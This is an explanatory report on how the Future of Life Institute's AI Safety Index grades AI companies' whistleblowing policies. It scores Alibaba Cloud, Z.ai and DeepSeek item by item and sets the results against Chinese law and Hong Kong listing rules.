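# Whistleblowing criteria in AI safety indices, applied to AI companies under Chinese law

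## What the indices ask for and which Chinese companies they grade

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger known from the inside, usually as a current or former employee or a contractor. Much of the law on it developed around fraud, corruption and unsafe workplaces. Organisations that rate AI companies on safety now give credit to a developer that publishes a whistleblowing policy (who may report, to whom, and with what protection) and protects people who use it from retaliation, such as dismissal or a lawsuit. They also check whether the company's contracts stop staff from speaking out.

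The main rating of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its researchers collect evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and a panel of seven outside experts uses it to assign letter grades. The three whistleblowing indicators cover how much of its policy a company has made public, how good the policy is, and what has happened to staff who spoke up.

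The argument for including whistleblowing criteria is that outsiders can test a released model, but only staff can see a worrying result that the company kept to itself, a launch that went ahead over the safety team's objections, or a safety pledge that management quietly dropped. The Future of Life Institute argues that staff may be the first to notice such problems. The institute wants companies to publish their whistleblowing policies because an unpublished one can hide restrictive terms, and it notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens also publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. A good policy can still fail if staff do not trust it. Meta's policy scores reasonably well, yet the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

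### Inside the company, to an authority, or to the public

An internal whistleblowing report goes to a manager, a compliance officer, a hotline or a board committee. Confidential information stays inside the company, and the recipients may be able to stop a launch the same day. But they may also have made the decision that the report is about, so the Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives and for a channel run by an outside provider.

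Other reports go to a regulator, the police or another public authority. Chinese authorities run hotlines, websites and offices to receive them. Some US states have begun to legislate specifically for AI. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 prohibit developers of frontier models from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

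Public disclosure means taking the concern to the press or the public, such as through a newspaper, a social media post or a book. It is irreversible, and it is the route most likely to reveal something that the company or the state has good reason to protect. The Future of Life Institute therefore looks for protection only where internal and regulatory channels have failed or the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. Few companies anywhere promise even that, and Anthropic, which has the best overall grade, earned no credit on this item.

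For an employee in China, whether a report is lawful can depend on who receives it. Sending a file of test results to the board might be ordinary work, and sending it to a ministry might be a proper report, but sending it to a journalist might be grounds for a lawsuit or worse. If a company's code says "employees may raise concerns", a grader should not assume that this covers reports to anyone beyond the board.

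### Confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement clauses

A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, forbids an employee from revealing company information. A non-disparagement clause forbids a current or former employee from criticising the company.

It is easy to break a non-disparagement clause without breaking an NDA, or the reverse. A former engineer who says that a company's safety testing is careless disparages the company but may reveal no secret. If the same engineer posts an unreleased chart of test results without comment, that breaches the NDA but criticises nobody. Companies have ordinary reasons for NDAs, since an AI developer's model weights and training methods are worth a great deal to competitors. It is harder to find a safety reason for a ban on criticism. In one of its items, the Future of Life Institute asks companies to state explicitly that neither kind of term can prevent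 whistleblowing about safety, but it does not ask them to give up NDAs.

These terms became an issue for AI companies in May 2024, when Vox reported on the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. Willison (2024) quoted the central passage, which barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who broke it, could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that was probably worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo then reported on leaked documents that contained the equity terms and that Altman and other senior executives had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)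 reports that the company confirmed on 23 May that it was releasing most former employees from the clauses.

The affair changed what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) records that OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after the press reports. Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024.

Graders also ought to be wary of treating an absence of reported disputes as a good sign. The institute's researchers found no public record of NDA disputes at Z.ai or DeepSeek, which could mean that neither company uses such terms or that former staff are complying with them. OpenAI's agreement was hard to see from outside as long as the people who had signed it complied.

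### Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek

The Index covers three Chinese developers. Z.ai has been included since the first edition in late 2024, and DeepSeek joined in July 2025. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) lists Alibaba Cloud among the eight companies in the December 2025 edition. The institute selects companies based on their models' ranking on a public leaderboard and their continued investment in frontier systems, and it wants at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on the selection date in April 2026, but the institute kept it in for one more edition. The Index does not grade the large Chinese developers ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot AI.

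**Alibaba Cloud** is the cloud-computing arm of Alibaba Group, the e-commerce company from Hangzhou, and develops the Qwen models. It is not publicly listed itself, but its parent's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. Some of the rules that apply to its staff are group rules. The only Alibaba text the institute could score for whistleblowing was the group's code of ethics, as filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

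**Z.ai**, also known as Zhipu AI, is the Beijing developer of the GLM models and grew out of research at Tsinghua University. Its shares trade in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, so the AI developer is itself the listed company.

**DeepSeek** is private. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). It first took outside money in June 2026, in a round of more than $7 billion. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reported that Liang put in a controlling share himself, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the top backers. A second round followed in October, reportedly of $15 billion and ahead of a possible Shanghai listing (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO*).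 The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gives a slightly higher sum and reports that powerful state-backed institutions took part.

A stock exchange can require listed companies to adopt policies and make disclosures that the general law leaves to their discretion. Hong Kong's exchange applies much of its corporate governance code, including a provision on whistleblowing, on a "comply or explain" basis, which means a listed company must either follow the provision or say publicly why it does not. The exchange's rules apply to Alibaba Group and Z.ai but not to DeepSeek, which is unlisted. Unless DeepSeek lists, Liang largely decides what it publishes about its treatment of staff.

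### The ranks of Chinese rules

Chinese rules on AI differ in legal rank, though news coverage tends to call them all "laws" or "regulations". The rank of a rule matters a good deal to an employee who wants to rely on it. China's Legislation Law sets the order of the upper ranks, and a higher rule prevails over a lower one where they conflict.

| Rank | Who issues it | Example | What an employee can do with it |
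|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Data Security Law (2021) | Rely on it directly before a court or labour arbitrators |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, the central government's cabinet | Regulations on the Management of Network Data Security (2025) | Rely on it directly, so long as no law contradicts it |
| Ministry measure | One or more ministries or national agencies | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) | Report a breach to the regulator; cite it in court, with less weight |
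| Guiding opinion or other policy document | State Council, ministries | Guidance on the "AI+" initiative | Quote it in support of an argument; it creates no claim |
| Recommended standard | National standards bodies | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services | Nothing by itself; it counts where a regulator or a contract refers to it |

Cities and provinces also make rules, which rank below national law. Those on AI mostly promote the industry and create few new prohibitions.

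An employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement so broad that it forbids reports to a regulator. If a national law gives people the right to make such reports, the employee can argue that the agreement is void to the extent that it forbids them, because under the Civil Code a contract term can be void if it breaks a mandatory provision of a law or a State Council regulation. The argument is much weaker if the right appears only in a ministry measure, since breaching a measure does not ordinarily void a contract. If the right appears only in a guiding opinion, the employee can quote the opinion in support but cannot base a legal claim on it.

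The Future of Life Institute gives its panel a similar ranking, but groups laws, State Council regulations and ministry measures in the top tier as "national binding instruments". This is reasonable for predicting how companies behave, because a regulator can enforce any of the three, with penalties across the system of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, as well as suspension of the service. Companies also follow standards that carry no penalty, such as GB/T 45654-2025, which supplies the method for the security assessments that providers carry out under the 2023 measures. But a company's duty to a regulator does not in itself give an employee a right against the company, so a dismissed engineer gains little from a measure that only the regulator can enforce.

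A company's own policy ranks below all of these. Chinese courts can still treat an employer's internal rules as a source of rights and duties if the employer consulted staff as the law requires, made the rules known to them, and included nothing that conflicts with higher rules. A company that promises its staff more protection than the law demands can therefore be held to that promise. But it cannot permit what the law forbids, so a clause allowing staff to send state secrets to a newspaper would not protect anyone who relied on it.

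### Chinese law or company choice?

All three Chinese companies score at or near zero for the quality of their whistleblowing policies. The low scores may come from Chinese law or from what the companies have chosen to write and publish.

Chinese law, or at least the Chinese setting, may partly explain how these companies score. The Future of Life Institute stated in the grading sheet for its panel that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, "especially in the area of AI safety". It had already acknowledged in its 2025 edition that its method is rather Western-centric and may lower Chinese companies' scores, because it rewards self-governance and information-sharing, which are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Some items, especially protection for talking to the press, seem difficult to reconcile with Chinese secrecy rules.

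Even if no statute obliges a company to protect whistleblowers, it can still do so under its own rules, and companies elsewhere earn many of their points for promises that no law required. Mistral, the French developer, scores near zero, the same as Alibaba, although it operates under the European Union's whistleblowing directive, one of the models for the institute's criteria. Mistral says that it has a formal whistleblower policy but has not published it. Google has no public policy either, but it described its internal one in the institute's company survey and scores close to the top. Z.ai returned the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies that did not respond to the survey.

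This suggests that company choice is the larger part of the explanation, though the totals cannot prove it. The institute gives a zero wherever it finds no information, so a company legally barred from making a promise gets the same score as one that could have made it but didn't. Distinguishing the two requires checking, for each criterion, whether any Chinese rule would stop a company from putting the promise in writing and whether an employee could enforce it.

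## How a whistleblowing policy is scored

The Index's governance domain has three whistleblowing indicators (policy transparency, policy quality, and reporting culture and track record) and one for company structure, which covers whether a company's legal form lets it put safety ahead of profit. The Future of Life Institute records all three Chinese developers as for-profit companies, so they could most easily improve their governance scores through whistleblowing. In early December, the institute's home page still showed the July 2026 edition.

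### Policy transparency

For this indicator, the institute considers only what an outsider can open without paying or logging in. It wants to see what people can report, whom the policy protects, which channels exist, who oversees them, and what the company promises about investigations and retaliation. It defines three tiers:

1. No transparency.
2. Fragments public: outsiders can read parts of the policy, for example in a code of conduct.
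3. Full policy public. A policy reaches level 3a if it does not send the reader to internal documents that outsiders cannot open. Level 3b is for companies that also publish results, such as the number of reports, what the company did about them, and whether staff trust the system.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute put OpenAI in the third tier, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the second, and Z.ai and DeepSeek in the first. The two later editions describe what each company has published but don't name a tier. If the same definitions were applied to the July 2026 evidence, Z.ai and DeepSeek would stay in the first tier, and Alibaba would be in the second because its parent's code of ethics is public. Anthropic would move up to the third, although its broader whistleblowing policy, on breaches of law and company rules, remains internal. The policy it published covers breaches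 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Probably no company reaches 3b, since all nine score zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work.

*Call on AI Companies*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written when only OpenAI had published its policy, argues for this indicator. It reasons that employees naturally try internal channels first, so those channels have to work, and that outsiders cannot judge a policy they cannot read. Similarly, the examples of a healthy risk culture in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI include reminding workers of the whistleblowing policy every year and posting it on the company's website.

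### The 29 quality items

Most of the quality items come from three texts: ISO 37002, an international standard on running a whistleblowing system; the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) guidelines for companies; and the EU Whistleblowing Directive of 2019, which sets minimum protections that member states must write into law. The seven-day and three-month deadlines below come from the directive. The institute added four items specific to AI. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps people at AI companies who want to flag risks, supported this part of the institute's research.

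The institute marks each item from 0 to 10. The table lists all 29 items, with the July 2026 marks for Anthropic, which has the highest total, and for Alibaba, the only Chinese company with any points. The bold rows show each group's average and how much a full mark on one item in the group adds to the total.

| Item | What the policy or system needs | Anthropic | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Channels, access and coverage** | **8 items, 0.25 each** | **8.25** | **1.63** |
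| Protected persons | Covers current, former and prospective staff, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and people who help a reporter | 9 | 2 |
| Accessibility | Everyone covered can easily find the policy | 10 | 2 |
| External reporting | Explains outside channels and the right to use them without going through the company | 10 | 0 |
| Multiple channels | Accepts written, spoken and in-person reports | 10 | 2 |
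| Anonymous two-way contact | Lets investigators and an anonymous reporter exchange messages securely | 10 | 0 |
| Ombudsperson | An outside provider runs one of the channels | 10 | 0 |
| Executive oversight | Has a separate route for reports about senior executives or directors | 0 | 0 |
| Scope | Covers at least breaches of law and of the code of conduct, with clear limits | 7 | 7 |
| **Protection from retaliation** | **7 items, 0.29 each** | **7.00** | **0.29** |
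| Confidentiality | Protects the identity of the reporter and of anyone named in the report | 10 | 0 |
| Public disclosure | Protects responsible disclosure to the media if other channels fail or danger is imminent or manifest | 0 | 0 |
| Prohibited practices | Bans retaliation and lists examples, such as demotion | 10 | 2 |
| Later monitoring | The company watches for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation | 0 | 0 |
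| NDA exceptions | States that NDAs and non-disparagement clauses cannot block safety reports | 9 | 0 |
| Good faith | Protects honest mistakes and sets a high bar for punishing false reports | 10 | 0 |
| Handlers | Protects staff who receive, investigate or support reports | 10 | 0 |
| **Investigation** | **5 items, 0.40 each** | **3.00** | **0.40** |
| Impartial recipient | Names an independent person or department, ideally attached to the board | 5 | 2 |
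| Acknowledgment | Promises written confirmation within seven days | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback | Promises news of the investigation within three months | 0 | 0 |
| Investigators | Are independent, understand AI safety and have enough resources | 10 | 0 |
| Appeal | Gives a right of appeal to an independent body or board committee | 0 | 0 |
| **System governance** | **5 items, 0.40 each** | **0.00** | **0.00** |
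| Effectiveness metrics | Tracks outcomes, delays, appeals, retaliation and reporter satisfaction | 0 | 0 |
| Data retention | Sets how long to keep records, typically five to seven years, and how to delete them | 0 | 0 |
| Documentation | Has secure case management with an audit trail | 0 | 0 |
| Training | Trains all staff regularly, with special courses for managers and investigators | 0 | 0 |
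| Certification | An outside auditor regularly checks the system | 0 | 0 |
| **AI-specific provisions** | **4 items, 0.50 each** | **10.00** | **0.00** |
| Safety commitments | Protects reports that the company broke its safety framework or public safety promises | 10 | 0 |
| AI safety bodies | Protects reports of AI risk to outside safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 |
| Risk transparency | Protects reports of deceived evaluators, regulators or public, or of suppressed test results | 10 | 0 |
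| Risk management | Protects reports of poor risk assessment, weak cybersecurity or pressure to deploy | 10 | 0 |

The grading sheet has no key for the marks in between, so a grader has to judge what separates a 2 from a 7.

### How the items add up

The institute does not publish a formula for the total. The published figures do fit one, which is to average the items within each group and then take the plain average of the five group averages. For Anthropic:

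(8.25 + 7.00 + 3.00 + 0 + 10.00) ÷ 5 = 5.65, published as 5.7

And for Alibaba:

(1.63 + 0.29 + 0.40 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.46, published as 0.5

The average of the group averages reproduces all eight totals in the Future of Life Institute's item table from December 2025. A plain average of all 29 items does not fit, since it would give Anthropic 5.9 and Alibaba 0.6. Anyone repeating the calculation should start from the item scores, because the institute rounds its printed group scores to whole numbers, and Anthropic's rounded scores average only 5.6.

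Three of the nine published totals for July 2026 do not match the item scores. The items give Google 5.8, xAI 1.2 and Mistral 0.1, but the published totals are 5.6, 1.0 and 0.5. These look like clerical errors. Google's four AI-specific items all score 10, but the printed group score is 9, its December average, and using 9 gives the published total. xAI's printed group scores and total are also the December ones. Mistral's printed group scores and total are identical to Alibaba's, although its item scores are lower. The discrepancies don't affect the Chinese companies' scores, but Mistral probably scored below Alibaba rather than tying with it.

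The five groups count equally but differ in size, so an item in a smaller group is worth more. A full mark adds 0.25 to the total for a channels item and 0.5 for an AI-specific item. Four sentences protecting the right kinds of AI safety report could in principle earn 2 points out of 10, as much as all eight channels provisions. The institute has not said whether it intended this weighting. The weighting does suit an index about AI safety, since a generic corporate hotline policy with nothing on AI can score at most 8.

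Companies miss the most points in the investigation and system governance groups. Only OpenAI earns any points for acknowledging reports within seven days, and only Meta earns any for training. No company earns points for later monitoring, effectiveness metrics, data retention, documentation or certification. One full mark in either group adds 0.4, nearly Alibaba's whole score.

### Missing information and survey answers

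Missing information scores 0, so a zero can mean either that the company hasn't made a promise or that it has made it in a document outsiders cannot read. For example, Alibaba's code mentions separate whistleblower rules and procedures, but the institute had only the code to score.

A company can fill such gaps without publishing its policy, by answering the 16 whistleblowing questions in the institute's survey. Most are multiple choice, and the institute publishes the answers in full but cannot verify them. Meta, for example, did not return the survey for the December 2025 edition and scored 2.2. For the July 2026 edition, it answered the survey, kept its main policy private, and scored 4.7. The AI-specific items alone account for 1.5 points of the rise, although Meta said it was still developing its protocol for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework.

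Answers from earlier surveys also carry over. xAI did not return the 2026 survey, so the institute scored it on its answers from the previous edition. Google and Z.ai both chose "No changes since last year", which skips the whistleblowing section. Google still earned points for its earlier answers, but Z.ai had skipped the questions before too and earned none.

Google's marks help test how stable the scoring is. Google reported no changes, yet 11 of its 29 marks moved between December and July. Its mark for anonymous two-way contact fell from 10 to 0, and its mark for protecting handlers rose from 0 to 8. Google may have changed a public document, but other companies' marks on these two items moved in the same way. OpenAI and Meta also dropped from 10 to 0 on anonymous contact, and every company had scored 0 on handlers in December. It seems more likely that the institute read the items differently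 the second time. A gap of half a point between two companies, or between two editions, may well result from the marking, but the gap of about 5 points between the Chinese companies and the leaders is much too large to explain that way.

### Reporting culture and track record

The third indicator has no numerical score. The institute's researchers write up what they can find on documented cases, the use of NDAs and non-disparagement clauses, how leaders talk about internal critics, outside evidence on whether staff feel safe, leaks, and departures over safety. Under the panel's guidance, a company with good practice should have at least one anonymised survey in which 70 percent or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, no credible retaliation case in the past 24 months, and a public commitment not to enforce old NDAs on safety topics. The guidance also says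 that evidence from the past 24 months should count twice as much as older evidence, to reward companies that reform.

The main incident listed against Alibaba already counts for less under that rule, because it dates from 2021. The company dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The researchers list nothing more recent for Alibaba, and they found no reported incidents for Z.ai or DeepSeek.

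The entries depend heavily on what reaches courts and newspapers. Google's record includes Victoria Woodall's claim to a London employment tribunal that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager, and a note that the judge dismissed all her claims. Under the guidance, few public leaks count as a good sign, on the theory that staff leak when internal channels fail. That may often be right, but a company can also have few leaks because its staff are afraid to talk.

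### From evidence to a grade

No fixed rule determines how the quality score affects the grade. The institute sends the evidence to its panel of seven. Each panelist who covers governance gives every company one letter grade for the whole domain, weighting the four indicators as they see fit. An F means "no credible accountability framework", and a D means weak governance with vague roles and limited channels for reporting or oversight. The institute averages the letters on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0, and keeps each panelist's grades confidential.

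This table gives the quality scores from the last two editions and the governance grades from the last three. A dash means the edition did not cover the company.

| Company | Quality, Dec 2025 | Quality, July 2026 | Grade, July 2025 | Grade, Dec 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | A- | B- | B |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | D | C- | C- |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | C- | C+ | C |
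| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | D- | D | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | C- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | D+ | D- |
| Mistral | – | 0.5 | – | – | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | D+ | D | F |

Grades correlate only loosely with quality scores. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have almost the same quality score, but their grades are more than a full letter apart, probably because of Anthropic's unusual corporate structure and Google's record of disputes with staff. xAI has twice Alibaba's quality score but a lower grade. Reviewers disagreed about how to judge Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral on so little evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. All three still got an F, so having no reported retaliation did not make up for having no published policy.

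The overall score is the simple average of six domain scores, including governance. If Z.ai raised its governance grade from F to C and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise from 0.88 to about 1.2, a little below Meta's 1.32. A whistleblowing policy could plausibly account for much of that increase, but it could not bring the company's score close to the leaders'.

### Changes since July 2025

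In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 report, Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D+ for governance and ranked above Google DeepMind and Meta, although neither Chinese company had published anything on whistleblowing. The governance domain then had five indicators, including one on lobbying against AI safety regulation. American companies had lobbied against such laws and the Chinese ones had no comparable record, which may explain the ranking. By December 2025 the institute had moved policy engagement to the information-sharing domain, so whistleblowing now makes up three of the four governance indicators, up from three of five.

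The Chinese companies' governance grades have fallen in every edition since, although their whistleblowing scores did not change between the last two. Alibaba's marks are the same on every item. The Future of Life Institute does not explain the drop. The panel's membership changed, from six people in July 2025 to eight in December and seven in July 2026, and not every member grades every domain. In December the institute required only three grades per domain, and with so few, one new grader can noticeably shift the average. The drop also came after the institute had begun briefing the panel on Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer.

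Other companies have since published or disclosed more. In December, Anthropic had no public policy, but the Future of Life Institute recorded that the company said it planned to share more soon. By the next edition it had done so, and its accessibility score rose from 0 to 10.

The institute also reworded the item on reports to AI safety bodies. The December version named the British and American government institutes as examples, along with "other international regulatory bodies". The July version refers only to external AI safety bodies and regulators in general, so a policy that protects reports to a Chinese regulator now clearly fits.

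### Other indices

No other index appears to score these companies' whistleblowing policies item by item. The Future of Life Institute names several related projects but describes none of them as rating whistleblowing. The closest is by SaferAI, a nonprofit that ranks companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. Its risk governance criteria, which are reused in the Index for a different domain, include a safety-oriented culture, so protection for staff who speak up could count toward that broader judgment. The three Chinese developers could not currently get credit for such protection, because none of them has published a safety framework for SaferAI to rate. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's tracker of how companies work to avert catastrophic risks, was last updated in September 2025. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open developers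 are about their models.

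## What Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek have published

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for the July 2026 Index until 3 June 2026. For the three Chinese developers, the only document it found to score on whistleblowing was Alibaba's code of ethics. It gave all three companies an identically worded recommendation to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy, because they have no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel.

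That seems fair to DeepSeek but too harsh on Alibaba and Z.ai. Alibaba runs a reporting website and has published an anti-corruption policy that promises to protect employees who report. Z.ai described a whistleblowing channel in a report to its Hong Kong shareholders in spring 2026. Neither company seems to have had AI safety in mind, but the texts touch on about a dozen of the Index's 29 quality items.

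### Alibaba's policy and reporting websites

Alibaba filed the code of ethics with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2014 as part of its New York share offering. According to the institute's summary, employees should report violations of the law, the code or group policies to a Compliance Officer, and the company promises not to retaliate. The filing is a weak basis for a grade in 2026 because it is twelve years old, and Alibaba's current pages and policies refer instead to a Code of Business Conduct, which has probably replaced the older code.

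The group's anti-bribery and anti-corruption policy is the most useful of the current texts. Alibaba applies it to every company in its consolidated accounts, including Alibaba Cloud. It covers employees, interns, people rehired after retirement, postdoctoral researchers, outsourced staff and consultants who work at the company, but not external consultants. Outsourced staff matter at an AI developer because they may label training data or test models and be the first to see problems there.

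Under the policy's tenth section, anyone with "reasonable cause" to suspect that a violation has occurred or may occur can report it through a website or an email address, both listed in the policy. Alibaba promises to keep reports strictly confidential, to share them only with people who need to know, and to protect employees who report in good faith from any form of retaliation. A specialised unit, the Integrity Compliance Department, receives and investigates the reports.

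The policy is undated. It refers to "business groups", a structure Alibaba adopted in 2023, so it is probably no older than that. The Chinese version prevails if it differs from the English, so a grader should check it before giving or withholding marks over a single English phrase.

Alibaba's *廉正与合规* ("Integrity and Compliance"), a page on the group's website, describes a reporting channel open to more people. Alibaba invites anyone, including customers, business partners and shareholders, to report questionable, unethical or illegal behaviour. It encourages but does not require them to give their names. It promises confidentiality "within the limits allowable by the applicable laws and regulations", and says it will not tolerate retaliation against anyone who has provided information in good faith or assisted in an investigation. The Index has an item for people who assist, whom few company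 texts mention. Alibaba had published the same core text at an older address before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

Alibaba notes at the bottom of the page that the contact details are only for ethical issues concerning the group's employees, and it directs complaints about its business operations and services elsewhere. A report that an engineer took a bribe clearly qualifies, but the person opening a report that Qwen gives dangerous advice might see it as a complaint about a service.

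Alibaba International Digital Commerce, which runs the group's shopping sites outside China, defines reportable matters more broadly. Besides bribery, its *Note for Reporting* covers unfair competition, deliberate acts that leak data, breaches of export controls, insider trading, and serious failures of product or service safety that harm consumers. The business reserves the right to take legal action over false reports, but only against people who knew the information was false. This limit comes close to meeting the Index's good-faith item.

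The same notice lists disclosing the company's confidential information as a violation that the integrity team handles, with no exception for disclosures in the public interest. A colleague could therefore use the portal to report an employee who had sent safety documents to a journalist. Alibaba Cloud belongs to a different part of the group, so its staff cannot rely on this notice. The notice mainly shows that an Alibaba business can add subjects such as product safety to its reporting channel without much difficulty.

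According to Alibaba's *Business integrity*, every employee must take training and pass an exam on the Code of Business Conduct each year, and the latest pass rate was 100 percent. Two board committees oversee compliance and sustainability. An independent director chairs one of them, the Compliance and Risk Committee, according to Alibaba's *Standardizing Corporate Governance*. Neither Alibaba's policy nor its integrity page gives an address for contacting that committee directly, and an employee with a complaint about a senior executive has to start with the Integrity Compliance Department.

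A grader could look next at the group's yearly reports. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) is dated 20 May, two weeks before the institute's cut-off, and includes a corporate governance report. Alibaba (2025) was the group's fourth annual environmental, social and governance (ESG) report, and Alibaba's *Ratings & Awards* lists a 2026 edition. The institute cites none of these in its whistleblowing evidence.

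### Z.ai's first ESG report

Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in early 2026, and its board approved its first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* on 27 March. FinancialReports' list of the company's filings, *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, shows the annual report under 19 April, next to the ESG report. Both were available well before the Index's cut-off. The institute still recorded finding no public whistleblower policy, which is literally true because the ESG report describes a reporting channel but does not include the policy itself.

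Z.ai describes its reporting channel in a few sentences of a section on bribery and corruption. It has formed a "Sunshine Management Committee" of senior managers (Chinese companies often use "sunshine" as a name for anti-corruption work). The committee has a dedicated email address, which Z.ai calls an independent reporting channel, and the company promises anonymous reporting and protection against retaliation. The board's audit committee supervises the company's anti-corruption work, and the Internal Control and Audit Department coordinates it.

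Z.ai has also set up a special fund to encourage people to report under their real names, and it gives cash to whistleblowers who provide key evidence that the company can verify. Companies get no credit for rewards under any of the Index's 29 items. Rewards suit bribery cases, where a payment record can settle the matter, better than safety concerns, where competent engineers may see the same test results and disagree about the danger.

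Z.ai omits several details that a potential reporter would need. It does not print the email address, although it prints one for investors. It does not say who may report, how it will investigate, or when the reporter will hear back. It refers to a Code of Ethical Conduct for Employees but does not link to it. It also does not mention former staff, although 445 people left the company in 2025, and it had 937 employees at the end of that year. The performance tables do not include the number of whistleblowing reports.

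Elsewhere in the *Environmental, Social and Governance Report*, Z.ai describes more informal channels. Staff can leave anonymous notes in suggestion boxes in the restrooms on each floor. They can also join a chat group or book a meeting with a "Chief Service Officer", through whom they can reach senior management. Z.ai presents these channels as ways to improve workflows and the office. Someone could use a suggestion box to warn about a model, but Z.ai does not promise to protect employees who do so.

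Two other passages come closer to AI safety. Z.ai's Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee reviews models before development and again before a service launches, and sets up "complaint and reporting channels" at launch. These channels are probably for users, since they appear beside service agreements and public-opinion monitoring. In August 2025 the company also trained contacts from its business lines in how to report data-security problems. So Z.ai already has people whose job is to hear about unsafe models and leaked data, but it has not publicly told its staff that they can report to those people with the same protection as someone who reports a bribe.

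Z.ai returned the institute's survey without answering the whistleblowing questions. A short description there of the committee, the email address and the promise of anonymity would probably have earned Z.ai a few marks, even if it had published nothing more.

### DeepSeek

The institute found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, and the company did not answer the survey. DeepSeek may well have internal rules, as most companies of its size do, but outsiders cannot credit it for rules they have not seen.

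DeepSeek's ownership helps explain the difference. Alibaba and Z.ai describe their channels mainly in documents for investors and regulators. DeepSeek has no public shareholders, so it has no annual, governance or ESG report that could include such a description.

DeepSeek is reportedly considering a Shanghai listing, which would at least partly change this. China's Basic Standard for Enterprise Internal Control, issued in 2008 by the finance ministry and four other authorities, requires companies listed on the mainland to set up systems for receiving reports and complaints and for protecting the people who make them. They must also set up a dedicated hotline and tell all staff about both systems. The standard encourages large unlisted companies to follow it too, so DeepSeek could adopt such systems now. But the standard does not require companies to show their rules to outsiders, so DeepSeek's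 result on the Index's transparency indicator would still depend on whether it chose to do so.

### The listing rules behind these texts

Three sets of rules account for much of what the listed companies have written.

The broadest provision is D.2.6 of Hong Kong's Corporate Governance Code. It calls on a listed company to have a whistleblowing policy and system that let employees and those who deal with the company, such as customers and suppliers, raise concerns in confidence and anonymously about possible improprieties in any matter related to the company. The concerns should go to the audit committee or another committee with a majority of independent non-executive directors. A company that does not comply with the provision must explain why.

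"Any matter" includes a concealed safety test. A Hong Kong-listed AI developer that protected reports about AI risk would therefore be following the exchange's existing recommendation. However, the provision only covers having a policy and does not require the company to publish it.

Under item B7.2 of the exchange's ESG reporting code, which also applies on a comply-or-explain basis, companies must describe what they do to prevent corruption, how people can blow the whistle, and how they apply and check these arrangements. The item falls under the heading "Anti-Corruption", and in its index Z.ai refers readers from B7.2 to its chapter on business ethics. This is probably the main reason its whistleblowing channel appears in public only as an anti-bribery measure. Z.ai wrote roughly one paragraph, which can be enough to satisfy the item.

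The rules apply to the two companies from different dates. Alibaba came under the governance code in August 2024, when it made Hong Kong a primary listing alongside New York. Z.ai listed after the end of the 2025 financial year. Its 2025 annual report, published under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, includes a corporate governance report, but the first to cover nearly twelve months under the code will be the 2026 report, due in spring 2027. A committee of senior managers is not the recipient that D.2.6 describes, so Z.ai will have to show that whistleblowing reports also reach the audit committee, or explain why they do not. MiniMax, a Shanghai AI developer that also listed in Hong Kong in early 2026, is subject to the same rules. The Index does not grade it, but its filings would make a useful comparison.

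Alibaba also has to follow US rules because its shares trade in New York. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of a listed company, including a foreign one, to have procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to submit these complaints confidentially and anonymously. A complaint about a model's safety falls outside this requirement unless the company has also misled investors.

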